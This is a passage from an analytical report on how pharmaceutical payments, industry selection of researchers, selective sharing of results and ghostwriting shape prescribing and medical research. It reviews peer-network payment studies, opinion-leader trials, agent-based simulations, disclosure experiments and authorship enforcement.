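A better test would examine doctors whom the companies had not picked. The economists Leila Agha and Dan Zeltzer found such a group among the colleagues of paid doctors. Their paper, *Drug Diffusion through Peer Networks* (2022), studied three new blood thinners, Eliquis, Pradaxa and Xarelto, from 2014 to 2016. These drugs prevent strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. They cost more than $500 a month, many times the price of the older drug warfarin.

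Agha and Zeltzer counted two doctors as peers if Medicare records showed that both had treated at least 11 of the same patients in 2013. For each drug, 27% of the doctors received meals or travel and only 0.3% received speaking or consulting fees, which averaged $38,261 per recipient over the three years. Four in five of the doctors who received fees were cardiac specialists, and the companies tended to pay those who shared patients with many other doctors. Though few doctors received fees, 14% had a peer who did.

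The study followed each doctor from quarter to quarter and estimated how many more patients received the drug for each quarter with a payment.

| | Average patients on the drug per quarter | Extra patients per paid quarter | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors who received a fee | 5.94 | 0.37 | 6% |
| Doctors who received a meal | 1.11 | 0.06 | 5% |
| Doctors whose peer received a fee | 1.12 | 0.02 | 1.8% |

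The patient numbers are small because the data cover only a sample of Medicare patients, so Agha and Zeltzer multiply them by 5.4 to estimate the effect on all of a doctor's patients.

The effect on each peer was about a twentieth of the effect on the paid doctor, but a paid doctor had about 62 peers. Together, the peers added about 1.2 patients a quarter in the sample, against 0.37 for the paid doctor. Agha and Zeltzer estimate that fees of about $3,000 in a quarter brought in roughly $1,600 of extra quarterly sales through the doctor who received them and $5,300 through that doctor's peers. By these estimates, the extra quarterly sales exceeded the fees only when the peers' sales were included. This fits the accounts in company files of why firms cultivated well-connected doctors.

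They estimate that, over the three years, payments of all kinds raised annual spending on the three drugs from $6.2 billion to $7.6 billion, or 23%, and that peers who had received no fee accounted for about a quarter of the increase. For this total, they assume that doctors treated younger patients the same way as Medicare patients, and that companies would not have spent the money on other marketing.

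### How far the peer results rule out selection

The study contains direct evidence of selection, because doctors who later received payments were already prescribing more of the drug each quarter before the first payment, as were their peers. A simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed the continuation of that growth to the payment. Agha and Zeltzer subtracted the earlier trend and found that prescribing still grew faster after the first payment.

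In the raw figures, doctors with a paid peer prescribed the drug to an average of 1.12 patients a quarter and doctors without one to 0.45, a gap of 0.67. A doctor who received fees typically did so in about five of the twelve quarters. At 0.02 patients for each paid quarter, those fees would add about 0.1 to a colleague's total by the end of the study, so one paid peer could explain only about a seventh of the gap. Most of the gap probably reflects selection, meaning differences between doctors who have paid colleagues and doctors who don't.

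Something other than the payment, such as a local conference or an advertising campaign, could have affected both the paid doctor and the peers. However, the results barely changed when Agha and Zeltzer allowed for separate trends in each drug's use in each hospital region. The effect was also stronger where the two doctors shared more patients, at 0.028 extra patients against 0.008 where they shared fewer. The peers were apparently not changing their prescribing to win fees of their own, because primary-care doctors responded about as strongly as cardiologists, relative to their usual prescribing, although only 0.1% of them received fees, against 4% of cardiologists. These checks make a spillover from the paid doctor the most likely explanation, but a change inside a single hospital, such as a new treatment protocol, could still have coincided with the fee and influenced everyone who worked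 there.

It is less clear how the influence spreads. The paid cardiologist may talk about the drug, or a family doctor may see patients come back from the cardiologist with a prescription and conclude that the drug is good. Agha and Zeltzer's evidence favours the second explanation, because sharing a practice with the paid doctor had no detectable additional effect. Some of the effect may involve even less persuasion, since a family doctor who renews a cardiologist's prescription counts as prescribing the drug. Only 8% to 10% of the increase came from patients new to blood thinners, but this understates the number of new decisions, because each patient counts as new only once, and later prescriptions count as renewals.

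Estimates of the effect on the paid doctors themselves vary widely. Agha and Zeltzer's estimate of 5% for a meal is close to the 4% per payment that Carey and colleagues found with a similar design. Grennan and colleagues estimated that payments raised prescribing of statins, which lower cholesterol, by 73%. They compared hospitals that banned promotional meals with hospitals that did not, so their figure probably reflects the whole relationship between a company and a doctor rather than a single meal. Many small payments could together have a large effect even though each one adds little.

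### Whether patients gained

More prescribing might have helped patients, since only about half of those with atrial fibrillation who should receive a blood thinner under the guidelines got one. Agha and Zeltzer tested this by separating patients at high risk of bleeding, for whom the drugs are more dangerous, from those at low risk. If the companies had been teaching doctors to follow the guidelines, prescribing to high-risk patients should have fallen. Instead, a meal raised prescribing of blood thinners by 1.7% in both groups. Having a paid peer also raised doctors' prescribing to high-risk patients by an estimated 0.6%, but this estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

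The study did not track strokes or bleeding, so it doesn't show whether patients were better or worse off overall. Few other studies show this either. *Association between physicians' interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices*, an earlier review, covered 19 studies of sales visits, sponsored courses and gifts. In 15 of them, contact with companies was associated with more or poorer prescribing, but none measured what happened to patients. According to *Pharmaceutical industry payments and delivery of non-recommended and low value cancer drugs*, most research on payments had looked at doctors switching between equivalent drugs. Such switches mainly cost whoever pays for the prescription.

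### Trials of respected local doctors

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by randomly assigning which doctors come under an opinion leader's influence. They have not done this with drug marketing, but they have done it with medical guidelines, in trials where local opinion leaders encouraged colleagues to follow good practice. The researchers usually found these leaders by asking doctors in a community to name colleagues they considered knowledgeable and good teachers, so the leaders were chosen by their colleagues rather than by a company.

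One of the best-known trials, which Lomas and colleagues published in 1991, involved 76 doctors at 16 community hospitals in Canada. It tested ways to get them to follow a guideline that encouraged letting more women with a previous caesarean section attempt a vaginal birth. One group of doctors received training from an opinion leader, another received reports on its own performance, and a control group received neither. After two years, the doctors who received reports were no different from the control group. Among doctors trained by an opinion leader, the rate of attempted vaginal births was 46% higher and the rate of vaginal births 85% higher. Their patients also spent less time in hospital.

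These are relative increases, which look large when few women had vaginal births to begin with. Flodgren, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) report in *Local opinion leaders* that doctors with an opinion leader followed the guideline in about 15 more cases out of every 100 than doctors who received reports. They also fault the trial's analysis for treating its 3,552 women as independent cases. Women treated in the same hospital tend to get similar care, so this makes the result look more certain than it is. With 16 hospitals split between three groups, a few unusual hospitals could have changed the result a good deal.

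Cochrane publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. Its latest review on opinion leaders, by Flodgren and colleagues, covers 24 randomized trials published up to July 2018. For the 18 trials with usable data, the reviewers calculated how many more patients out of 100 received the recommended care when an opinion leader was involved.

| What the trials compared | Trials with usable data | Median gain, in percentage points | Middle half of results |
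|---|---|---|---|
| Any programme with opinion leaders against any without | 18 | 10.8 | 3.5 to 14.6 |
| Opinion leaders alone against nothing | 5 | 9.15 | −0.3 to 15 |
| Opinion leaders alone against one other method | 2 | 13.8 | 12 to 15.5 (full range) |
| Opinion leaders plus other methods against the same methods alone | 5 | 7.1 | −1.4 to 19 |
| Opinion leaders plus other methods against nothing | 10 | 10.25 | 0.6 to 15.75 |

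The headline figure of 10.8 points includes the effects of the reminders, lectures and reports that often accompanied opinion leaders. Flodgren and colleagues suggest that the 7.1 points in the fourth row may be a better estimate of what the leaders themselves added. That is more than the 4.3 points another Cochrane review found for performance reports, or the 2 points another found for printed educational materials. But results varied widely, and at least a quarter of the measures behind the 7.1 figure showed no improvement or a decline.

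The reviewers judged the evidence to be of moderate certainty because 13 of the 24 trials had a moderate or high risk of bias. The trials with a low risk of bias had nearly the same median as the others, which suggests that bias did not greatly affect the result. The reviewers could not tell whether researchers had left unsuccessful trials unpublished or whether patients became healthier. One trial in childbirth found a large fall in heavy bleeding, but most of the others that measured patients' health found little difference.

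### Where the trials and the payment records agree

Both kinds of evidence indicate that doctors change their practice when a respected colleague does something different or recommends it. The effect sizes aren't comparable, because the trials measure the effect of a programme that usually lasted months, in percentage points of patients treated correctly, while Agha and Zeltzer measure the effect of one quarter of payments on how many patients get one drug.

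Both the payment records and the trials also indicate that close contact matters. In the payment data, peers who shared more patients with the paid doctor responded more. In most of the trials, the leaders taught their colleagues in person. In three, they did little except sign summaries of the evidence about a particular patient, which the researchers faxed to the patient's doctor. Two of these trials, on heart disease drugs, found no effect. The third, on osteoporosis, found one, but it also included reminders and patient education, which may have caused the effect.

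The fax trials come closest to testing how much a respected name adds to a text's influence, and their results are evidence against a strong effect. That evidence is weak, though, because one trial included only 55 patients with heart failure and 117 with coronary disease, too few to detect a modest change. A fax about a single patient also differs from a journal article that sales representatives hand out and speakers cite in lectures.

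The trials are also a less certain guide to marketing because their leaders promoted treatments that the evidence supported, and colleagues may have followed them partly because the advice was good. A trial in which leaders promoted poor treatment would have been unethical. The payment records fill some of this gap, since payments raised prescribing to high-risk patients too. Agha and Zeltzer also cite a trial in which doctors received letters warning that they prescribed too much of the antipsychotic quetiapine. They read it as a sign that peer influence may not help to curb risky prescribing. This is only a hint that colleagues pass on enthusiasm for a drug more readily than caution, because a warning letter is a much weaker push than a consulting contract.

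### Why the effect of a ghostwritten article remains unmeasured

Many people believe that ghostwritten articles change what doctors prescribe. A 2010 staff report for the US Senate said that they "can have a significant impact", and Levin quotes Jay Siwek, a former editor of *American Family Physician*, as saying that they mislead doctors into prescribing more. Neither measured this effect. James Beck, a lawyer who has defended drug companies, told Levin that a writer's help does not alter the underlying data. That defence is reasonable for a trial report with sound numbers, but weaker for a review, because the writer of a review chooses which data to include.

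Neither the payment studies nor the trials can show whether ghostwritten articles change prescribing. Open Payments records which doctors received fees and meals, but not which doctors read an article. Companies promoting a drug usually commissioned articles, hired speakers and sent out sales representatives at the same time, so a rise in prescriptions could come from any of these. The trials had no ghostwriters or marketing messages. One of the fax trials sent some doctors the summaries without a signature, so it could separate the effect of the name from that of the text, but it tested advice on a single patient's care, not a review article.

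Another problem with the payment studies is that they can barely detect the effects of articles, because they compare doctors with one another. A review in a leading journal reaches paid and unpaid doctors alike, and if it leads both groups to prescribe more, the comparison cancels out its effect. Agha and Zeltzer's model removes any change that affects all doctors in a specialty in the same quarter, which is how a successful article would show up. Their estimate of the effect of payments could therefore be correct and still leave out everything that articles did.

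To isolate the effect of the byline, researchers would have to give similar doctors the same review, with a professor's name on some copies and the company's on the others, and then track what the doctors prescribe. Experiments that change only a text's disclosure come closer to this than any payment study, but they mostly measure what readers think of the text, not what they later prescribe.

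## Models of how choosing researchers can bias a field of honest people

Economists who study payments to doctors try to rule out selection, because a company that pays doctors who already like its drug may not have changed anyone's mind. In research, a company can profit from selection without changing anyone's mind. It can find researchers whose methods already tend to favour its product and fund more of their work. The researchers keep their views, but the field publishes more favourable results, and more newcomers learn the favourable methods. The philosophers Holman and Bruner named and simulated this process in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017).

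### How researchers judged heart-rhythm drugs

Holman and Bruner use the example of the heart-rhythm drugs described in the FDA's guidance. These drugs suppressed irregular beats after a heart attack but raised the death rate. Bernard Lown, a Harvard professor, proposed in 1979 that suppressing the beats would save lives, but he warned that the drugs could make the heart's rhythm worse and that most patients needed no treatment. His group gave the drugs only to high-risk patients and judged the drugs by how many patients died.

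Two other researchers, Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, were more enthusiastic. They judged the drugs by whether the irregular beats stopped. This is a surrogate measure, which stands in for the result patients care about. A trial using it took days or weeks, whereas a trial that counted deaths took years and cost far more.

Drug companies chose to work with researchers like Morganroth and Winkle. When manufacturers held a conference on how the FDA should evaluate these drugs, they had Morganroth chair it. One speaker called measuring deaths "unreasonably expensive", and another argued that Lown's system for grading patients by risk was unsuitable for research. Researchers with other views attended but did not get to present them.

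The methods Morganroth recommended changed little between 1978, before he worked with the companies, and 1986. He published a great deal with their money, and went on to write textbooks, organise symposia and sit on FDA advisory panels. Winkle also took company money, but the companies cancelled his contracts after he found signs of deadly side effects and began to test the drugs more rigorously. The surrogate measure became standard during the 1980s, even among researchers with no company funding.

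CAST, the trial that discredited the drugs, shows how badly the surrogate could mislead. According to *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators first gave the drugs to 2,309 heart attack survivors and kept only the 75% whose irregular beats the drugs suppressed. They then randomly assigned these patients to continue on a drug or take a placebo. By the surrogate measure, the drugs had worked for every patient in the comparison. But Journal Watch (1991) reported that, in the final count, 63 of the 755 patients on two of the drugs had died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo.

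Holman and Bruner blame the disaster mainly on industrial selection. That is hard to establish from one case, because cardiologists also had their own reasons to trust the surrogate. According to a commentary in Sensible Medicine, observational studies had linked rhythm disturbances to higher death rates, so it "made perfect sense" to suppress them. A cheap and plausible method might have spread without companies' help. Morganroth's and Winkle's histories do show that companies funded researchers for views they already held and dropped one who began to find problems.

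### A worked example

An invented example shows how much the choice of researchers can bias a field. Suppose ten researchers study a useless drug, and each publishes ten papers a year. Five use a method that favours the drug 70% of the time, and five use one that favours it 10% of the time. Of their 100 papers, 40 are favourable.

The manufacturer now pays the first five enough to triple their output. Later, three of the second five retire. Their replacements adopt the method of their most productive colleagues and get the same funding.

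| | Papers by the first method | Papers by the second method | Favourable papers | Share favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the funding | 50 | 50 | 40 of 100 | 40% |
| Five researchers triple their output | 150 | 50 | 110 of 200 | 55% |
| Eight now use the first method, two the second | 240 | 20 | 170 of 260 | 65% |
| The manufacturer stops paying | 80 | 20 | 58 of 100 | 58% |

A doctor who counted papers would have found most of them unfavourable at first and most of them favourable later, even though nobody in this example changed a view or wrote a dishonest paper. The last row shows that part of the bias remains after the money stops, because the newcomers keep using the method they learned.

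Imitation also speeds up. If newcomers copy researchers in proportion to their output, three in four would copy the first method at the second stage, when it accounts for 150 of the 200 papers, and more than nine in ten would at the third stage. But the share of favourable papers can never exceed 70%, the rate of the most favourable method in the field. A company that relies on selection alone therefore needs to find a researcher whose honest method already produces the results it wants.

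### Holman and Bruner's simulation

Their simulation adds beliefs to this picture. Twenty researchers compare two options, which in the heart example are leaving patients untreated and giving them the drug. Leaving them untreated succeeds 50% of the time and the drug 45%, but the researchers do not know this. The simulation then runs in rounds:

1. Each researcher tries whichever option he or she currently thinks better, on 50 to 100 patients, depending on how productive that researcher is.
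2. Each researcher's method of judging success makes the results look somewhat better or worse than they are. This bias is random at the start and stays with the researcher.
3. Researchers see their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to, and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.
4. The company funds anyone whose method makes the drug look better than it is by more than a set margin, such as three percentage points. A funded researcher can treat more patients each round, for example 20 or 100 more.
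5. In each round there is a 2% chance that a researcher leaves. The replacement starts with random beliefs and copies the method of an existing researcher, most likely a productive one.

The company's money directly affects only how much work a researcher does, not anyone's beliefs or methods. Still, the more the company spent, the less often the researchers settled on the better option, and even small sums made a clear difference.

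The effect depended on researchers using different methods. When all twenty used the same method, the company had nobody to select and its money had no effect. When methods varied a lot, the researchers often reached the wrong answer even without a company, because some of them had honest methods that happened to favour the drug. In this simulation, variety gave the company more to choose from, although philosophers of science often recommend it as a protection against bias.

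### Sharing only the favourable results

A company can also mislead people without paying for any research. In 1954 a committee set up by the American tobacco industry sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised research favourable to smoking. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) simulates this strategy.

In their model, scientists compare a familiar treatment that works half the time with a new one that works slightly more often. They run honest studies and publish all of them. Policymakers run no studies, start out sceptical of the new treatment, and update by Bayes' rule on the results they receive. Some results come directly from scientists. Others come from a propagandist, who reads every study and passes on only those in which the new treatment did worse. Under many of the modelled conditions, the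 scientists became more than 99% certain of the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite.

Chance produces the results that the propagandist needs. If the new treatment works 55% of the time, about 26% of ten-patient studies will show it working in fewer than half of their patients. That falls to about 13% of studies with 100 patients and less than 0.1% of studies with 1,000. So the propagandist does worse when studies are large or one treatment is much better than the other, and also when each policymaker hears from more scientists. But adding scientists to the field often helps the propagandist if policymakers still hear from only a few, because there are then more chance results to pass on.

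The invented example shows why this can work better than funding. Suppose a doctor reads ten of the original 100 papers at random, and four are favourable. A sales representative then hands over ten more, all favourable. The doctor has now seen 14 favourable papers out of 20, or 70%, more than the 65% the manufacturer got by tripling output and waiting for newcomers. If the doctor had read 50 papers at random, the same ten reprints would have raised the share only from 40% to 50%.

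Weatherall and colleagues also modelled a propagandist who runs studies and publishes only the convenient ones, much as the makers of gabapentin published one of two conflicting trials. The propagandist did best by splitting a fixed number of patients into as many small studies as possible. Weatherall and colleagues conclude that sharing other people's results is often the better strategy, since it costs less and people are less likely to dismiss the results as the company's own. Companies can also combine sharing with selection, because funding researchers with favourable methods produces more favourable papers to share.

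Funders can also bias a field by choosing researchers for their topics, even when all the results are correct. The tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose research convincingly linked asbestos to lung cancer, because another cause of lung cancer drew attention away from cigarettes. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls this "industrial distraction" and gives the example of Coca-Cola, which funds research on the link between inactivity and obesity. A reader could find no fault in any of these studies and still get the wrong idea of what causes most of the harm.

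### How far to trust the simulations

In Holman and Bruner's model, researchers accept one another's results without asking whether a colleague's method exaggerates. Real researchers argue about methods, so *An argumentative agent-based model of scientific inquiry* (2016) builds argument into its simulation. It warns that the simplifications in earlier simulations may limit what they show about real science. Argument ought to weaken the bias that selection causes, but it doesn't reliably prevent it. Lown's group openly disagreed with the surrogate measure, and doctors still prescribed the drugs widely.

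Another simplification is that the company knows exactly how biased each method is. Real companies know less, but they can read a researcher's publications, as the medical education firm that worked on gabapentin did before organising its meetings.

Holman and Bruner's assumption that money never changes a researcher's view is also unrealistic, but it makes their argument stronger. They adopted it to show that selection alone is enough to bias a field. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) cites psychological research on self-serving biases, which affect even people who sincerely believe that gifts and grants do not influence them. In practice, these biases would probably add to the effect of selection.

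The size of the effect is much less certain, because Holman and Bruner chose the number of researchers, the spread of their methods and the amount of funding themselves. Their larger grant, 100 extra patients a round, more than doubles the output of an average researcher. The simulations are good evidence that selection can mislead an honest field, but they can't show how much it misled cardiology. Weatherall and colleagues say the same about tobacco, where their case rests on historical documents as well as the simulation.

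### What weakens the effect

Pooled funding would stop the company from choosing which researchers get its money. In the invented example, the manufacturer's money first paid for 100 extra papers. If an independent body had spread that money evenly, each of the ten researchers would have written 20 papers, and the favourable share would have stayed at 40%. *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* (2022) makes the milder proposal that companies fund organisations instead of named researchers. This helps only if the organisation does not give the money to the same researchers the company would have chosen.

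Public funding can make matters worse. Holman and Bruner added a public agency to their simulation that supported anyone who treated more than 75 patients a round. A researcher who could treat 60 alone and 80 with the company's help would then get public money too. The company's choice of researchers therefore also influenced who got public money, and the researchers reached the right answer less often. When the agency ignored the work that the company had paid for, its funding helped considerably. This is difficult in practice because the agency has to know who paid for what. *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* similarly recommends that universities stop counting industry money as a sign of good performance.

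If all researchers used the same method, a company could not select them by method. But it could still try to influence which method they adopt, as the manufacturers did when they arranged the conference on evaluating heart-rhythm drugs. A shared method protects against bias only if the people who choose it care more about accuracy than cost.

Replication helps against selective sharing, since a chance result seldom repeats. It does much less against industrial selection, because a second study with the same method repeats the same bias, and a larger one makes the wrong answer look more precise. More trials of whether the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats would have confirmed that they did. CAST settled the matter because it measured deaths instead.

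### Whether sponsors simply pick the best researchers

Companies can reasonably reply that they fund people who are good at research. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) cites a 2005 study in which Gulbrandsen and Smeby found that academics with industry funding publish more than others. This finding fits that reply, but it also fits Holman and Bruner's account, in which the money causes the extra output.

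If a sponsor chose on ability alone, and the ablest researchers were spread evenly across methods, its funding would produce more research without biasing it. In the invented example, tripling the output of the best two researchers in each group leaves the favourable share at 40%. But ability and method are hard to separate. A company with no wish to mislead anyone may prefer a surrogate measure because it is quick and cheap, and the researchers who use it will then publish more and look more able.

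Research on social media shows the same difficulty. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, traced the ties between social media companies and 1,210 authors who wrote 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They added up the years in which each author had received funding from a company or worked with its staff on research. The top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the total. Authors with six or more of these articles almost always had a tie, and articles with ties had about twice the impact of the others.

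Industrial selection would produce this pattern, but so would companies simply wanting the best researchers. Prolific authors also have more chances to form a tie. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the greater impact comes from better data, publicity or the researchers themselves. Their evidence on topics is a little more informative. Ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, and rare in research on how the platforms work. Ability alone would explain that only if the best researchers happened to prefer the first topic. Access might explain it, since researchers who want to run experiments on a platform need its owner's cooperation.

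A better test would follow researchers who changed their methods and see whether their funding changed too. Winkle presumably did not become less able when he began testing heart-rhythm drugs more rigorously, but the companies cancelled his contracts. This is a single case, and Holman and Bruner take it from a book written after the disaster, when people were looking for someone to blame.

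## What disclosure, authorship rules, lawsuits and retractions have achieved

Medicine has few limits on which researchers companies can fund. Instead, legislators have made companies report what they pay doctors, journal editors have written rules on authorship, prosecutors and patients have sued, and critics have pressed journals to retract articles.

### Public records of payments

Before the Sunshine Act, readers depended on authors to declare their own ties to companies. A 2006 paper in *JAMA* reported that women who stopped taking antidepressants during pregnancy were five times as likely to relapse into major depression as women who continued. Adam Urato, a specialist in high-risk pregnancies, wrote to the journal that nine of the paper's authors had financial relationships with antidepressant makers but only two had disclosed them. The authors saw "no inherent conflict of interest",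 because the paper did not assess any one company's drug, but they apologised for the omission.

*JAMA* published the fuller disclosures as a separate correction. The journalist Maryanne Demasi reported in *JAMA's landmark antidepressant study still doesn’t tell the whole story* that anyone who opened the article online in 2026 still saw the incomplete version. The journal told her that its procedure in 2006 was to add a correction to the end of the article's PDF.

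Studies had already found that doctors did not reliably disclose their financial ties to industry when Congress passed the Sunshine Act as part of the Affordable Care Act, according to *Analysis of payments to GI physicians in the United States*. The Act required companies to report these ties. Authors' own disclosures remain incomplete. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Propensity Score-Matched Studies Evaluating Biologics and Biosimilars* examined 21 studies of drugs for inflammatory bowel disease. Of the 116 authors with relevant financial ties, 89 had disclosed them fully, 12 had disclosed some and 15 had disclosed none. Nearly a quarter had therefore left something out, though these studies cover only one small field.

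Payments were still rising in 2025, so the Act has not obviously discouraged them, although nobody knows what companies would have paid without it. The Act also does little to expose ghostwriting, because a company may have no payment to report when a professor signs an article without being paid, as Wyeth's guest authors apparently did.

### What readers do with a disclosure

Disclosure protects readers only if they take it into account. Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues tested whether doctors do in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012). They gave 269 internists summaries of three trials, each of a different made-up drug. They randomly varied how rigorous each trial was, by changing details such as its sample size, dropout rate and length of follow-up. They also varied the funding statement, which named a drug company, named the National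 Institutes of Health (NIH) or gave no funder.

The doctors recognised the better trials and were more willing to prescribe the drugs they tested. But they also rated company-funded trials lower, however rigorous the trials were. Their odds of prescribing a drug were about half as high when a company had paid for the trial as when the NIH had.

This worried the researchers. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Clinical Research* (2012) reports that they thought a trial's credibility should depend mainly on its methods, and a doctor who distrusts a large, well-run trial may withhold a good drug. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) took the doctors' side. They have a reasonable argument, because a summary contains only what the sponsor chose to report. Readers of the published article on sertraline, for example, could not have learned that a patient in the trial had died by suicide.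 The funder's name therefore gives readers some information that the described methods do not, but it is a crude guide, because it also leads them to distrust companies that reported everything.

Later experiments have mostly not found that disclosing industry funding makes readers trust a study less. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a 2014 trial with general practitioners, found no evidence that disclosing either had a large effect on their confidence in a study's conclusions. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a 2019 experiment, Dutch psychiatrists judged a trial of an invented antipsychotic equally reliable and relevant whether or not the summary disclosed industry funding, even though they were critical of the drug industry. Psychiatrists who saw sales representatives or received company funding found the trial more credible than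 others did. Contact with companies may have made them more trusting, or companies may have sought out psychiatrists who already trusted them.

The experiments' design may explain the conflicting results. Kesselheim's doctors knew that the trials were invented and that the researchers were studying funding disclosures, so some may have given the answer they thought a careful doctor should give. They also read several summaries with different funders, which drew attention to the funding. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) raises both objections to earlier studies and reports an experiment on real manuscripts.

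The researchers worked with the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, which collects authors' disclosures but does not normally show them to peer reviewers. Between 2014 and 2018, they sent the disclosures for 1,480 manuscripts to some reviewers and withheld them from others. Every manuscript in the main analysis had at least one reviewer of each kind. The reviewers did not know who the authors were.

Reviewers who saw the disclosures gave an average score of 2.74 on a scale from 1 to 5, and those who did not gave 2.70. For papers with a declared conflict, the averages were 2.96 with the disclosure and 2.85 without it. The confidence interval for that difference runs from −0.05 to 0.26, so any penalty for a declared conflict was probably tiny. The source of the money, whether a company, a government or a non-profit organisation, made no difference. Afterwards, the reviewers said that conflicts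 of interest were important and that they could correct for them, but when asked what score they would have given if they had been in the other group, they gave almost exactly the same score as before.

Loewenstein, an economist and psychologist, concluded in a statement from Carnegie Mellon University that doctors and academics "think they've dealt with" conflicts of interest by disclosing them, and that they haven't. That goes a little beyond the trial. Reviewers, unlike doctors who skim an abstract, have the full manuscript and time to study it, so those who judged the methods directly might have had no reason to change their scores. Disclosure did not make peer reviewers stricter at the one good journal where it was tested. The trial gives no reason to expect that reviewers would have caught bias that leaves no trace in the manuscript, such as a missing trial or a company's choice of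 author.

Disclosure may also change how the person with the conflict behaves. In an experiment that Loewenstein, Daylian Cain and Don Moore published in 2005, participants guessed the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance, with advice from others who had examined it closely. The researchers paid some advisers when the guesses were accurate and others when the guesses were high. Advisers who gained from high guesses gave higher advice, and they exaggerated still more when they knew that the guessers had been told about their incentive. The guessers discounted the advice, but too little to offset the extra exaggeration, so their guesses were less accurate than those of guessers who didn't know about the conflict.

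The advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected the guessers to discount their advice, or because they felt that a warning made exaggeration fair. The result may not carry over to journal articles, because academics have reputations to protect and the advisers in this game did not. Still, it undermines the assumption that disclosure can do no harm.

### Authorship rules and their enforcement

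Journals that follow the ICMJE typically ask every author to confirm in writing that they meet its authorship criteria, but mostly do not check. When a journal discovers ghostwriting, the World Association of Medical Editors recommends that it publish a notice naming the company and the submitting author, and alert the author's university.

Stern and Lemmens found little sign in 2011 that anyone policed or punished ghostwriting. Some editors had said that policing authorship was not their responsibility. Several established academics had been linked to ghostwritten papers, but no university seemed to have punished any of them publicly. Medical licensing bodies had imposed no serious sanctions in the few cases they examined.

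Universities had some understandable reasons to be cautious about investigating guest authors, and some bad ones. They often could not tell what a guest author had contributed to a paper, and they had a duty to protect staff from unjust accusations. But the academics involved also tended to be successful and to bring in grants. And since many laboratory heads claim authorship because of their position, an inquiry into one guest author could have raised awkward questions about many others.

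Even a strict journal could do little about ghostwriting without documents. The editors of *PLoS Medicine*, who had called for a ban on guest authors, described one such case in *Ghostwriting Revisited* (2011). An anonymous ghostwriter had told the blogger Philip Davis about publishing in many leading journals, including theirs. The editors asked Davis which papers these were, but he replied that naming them would identify his source, so they had no article to investigate.

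The drug companies' voluntary code, Good Publication Practice, has also changed since 2003. Under the third version, published in 2015, companies should give authors access to the relevant data, involve them at every stage of a paper, and disclose the sponsor's role. An update followed in 2022. Like the ICMJE's rules, the code depends on the people involved to report honestly what they did. It has probably helped make acknowledgements of medical writers more common, but other pressures, including the lawsuits, also encouraged this change.

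### Whether acknowledging the writer is enough

Medical writers argue that they make papers better. William Gattrell and colleagues, several of whom worked for a medical communications company, tested this in 2016 by checking trial reports against items from CONSORT, the standard guideline for reporting randomized trials. Of the 110 reports that acknowledged a medical writer, 43 (39%) fully reported at least half of the items, compared with 56 (21%) of the 265 that did not acknowledge one. Companies that hire writers also tend to employ statisticians and run well-documented trials, so the writers may not account for the whole difference. Still, a doctor who wants to know how the researchers randomized their patients may well learn more from a report prepared with a paid writer than from one an academic wrote without such help.

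Alastair Matheson, who had worked in medical communications for more than 20 years, thought this defence missed the problem. *Ghostwriting Revisited* summarises his argument that the drug industry had turned the ICMJE's rules to its own use, so that they made ghostwriting almost legitimate. The rules cover what each named person contributed, but not who began the project and decided its purpose.

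Even with DesignWrite planning and drafting his review for Wyeth exactly as it did, Eden could probably have qualified as its sole author if he had seriously criticised the draft and approved the final version. If the article had also thanked the writer and named Wyeth as the sponsor, a careful reader would have learned who paid, but not that the planners had chosen the conclusion before they chose him. Bosch and colleagues make a similar point about the ICMJE's requirement that authors approve the final version, since by then the company has usually made sure that the article meets its marketing goals.

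A report can cover every item on a checklist and still present a company's work under a professor's name, so Gattrell's figures do not refute Matheson's argument. But that argument does not show that the reports are wrong. An acknowledged company draft seems a modest problem in a trial report if the academics have checked the analysis, but a much larger one in a review.

Matheson proposed that journals give a paper's origin as much weight as its authorship, and list the company and its writers in the byline, where doctors look first. Companies would have little reason to welcome this, and if Kesselheim's results are right, it would lower confidence in some sound trials too. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* recommends a smaller change, that authors report their conflicts of interest and any procedures they used to stop those conflicts from influencing the trial. A statement that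 independent statisticians analysed the data is more useful to a reader than a list of consulting fees.

### Settlements and the idea of suing guest authors

The largest penalties have fallen on companies for promoting drugs off-label, meaning for unapproved uses. Many of these cases relied on the False Claims Act, which prohibits causing the US government to pay false claims. If a company's illegal promotion leads doctors to prescribe a drug off-label and a government health programme pays for it, the company may have to repay three times the cost plus a penalty for each claim. A private person with inside knowledge can bring the case and usually receives 15% to 25% of what the government recovers, which gives employees a strong reason to come forward.

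Ghostwritten articles can form part of the evidence in a lawsuit. In *Strom v. Scios*, the US government alleged that a company had sponsored ghostwritten articles to support off-label use of the heart drug Natrecor. The court held in 2009 that the allegations, if proved, would be enough for a claim. Stern and Lemmens point out that the case seems to have depended on the articles' claims about the drug rather than their authorship. An accurate ghostwritten article would have been hard to challenge in this way.

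They therefore proposed treating guest authorship itself as fraud. An author who signs a false authorship form deceives the journal, gains a credential and leaves subscribers with a worse journal than they paid for. If a subscription costs $100 and the journal publishes 100 articles a year, each subscriber loses $1 for every fraudulent article. Subscribers could sue together under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a law first aimed at organised crime, which would triple the damages. They could use it only against a guest author who had signed at least two such articles.

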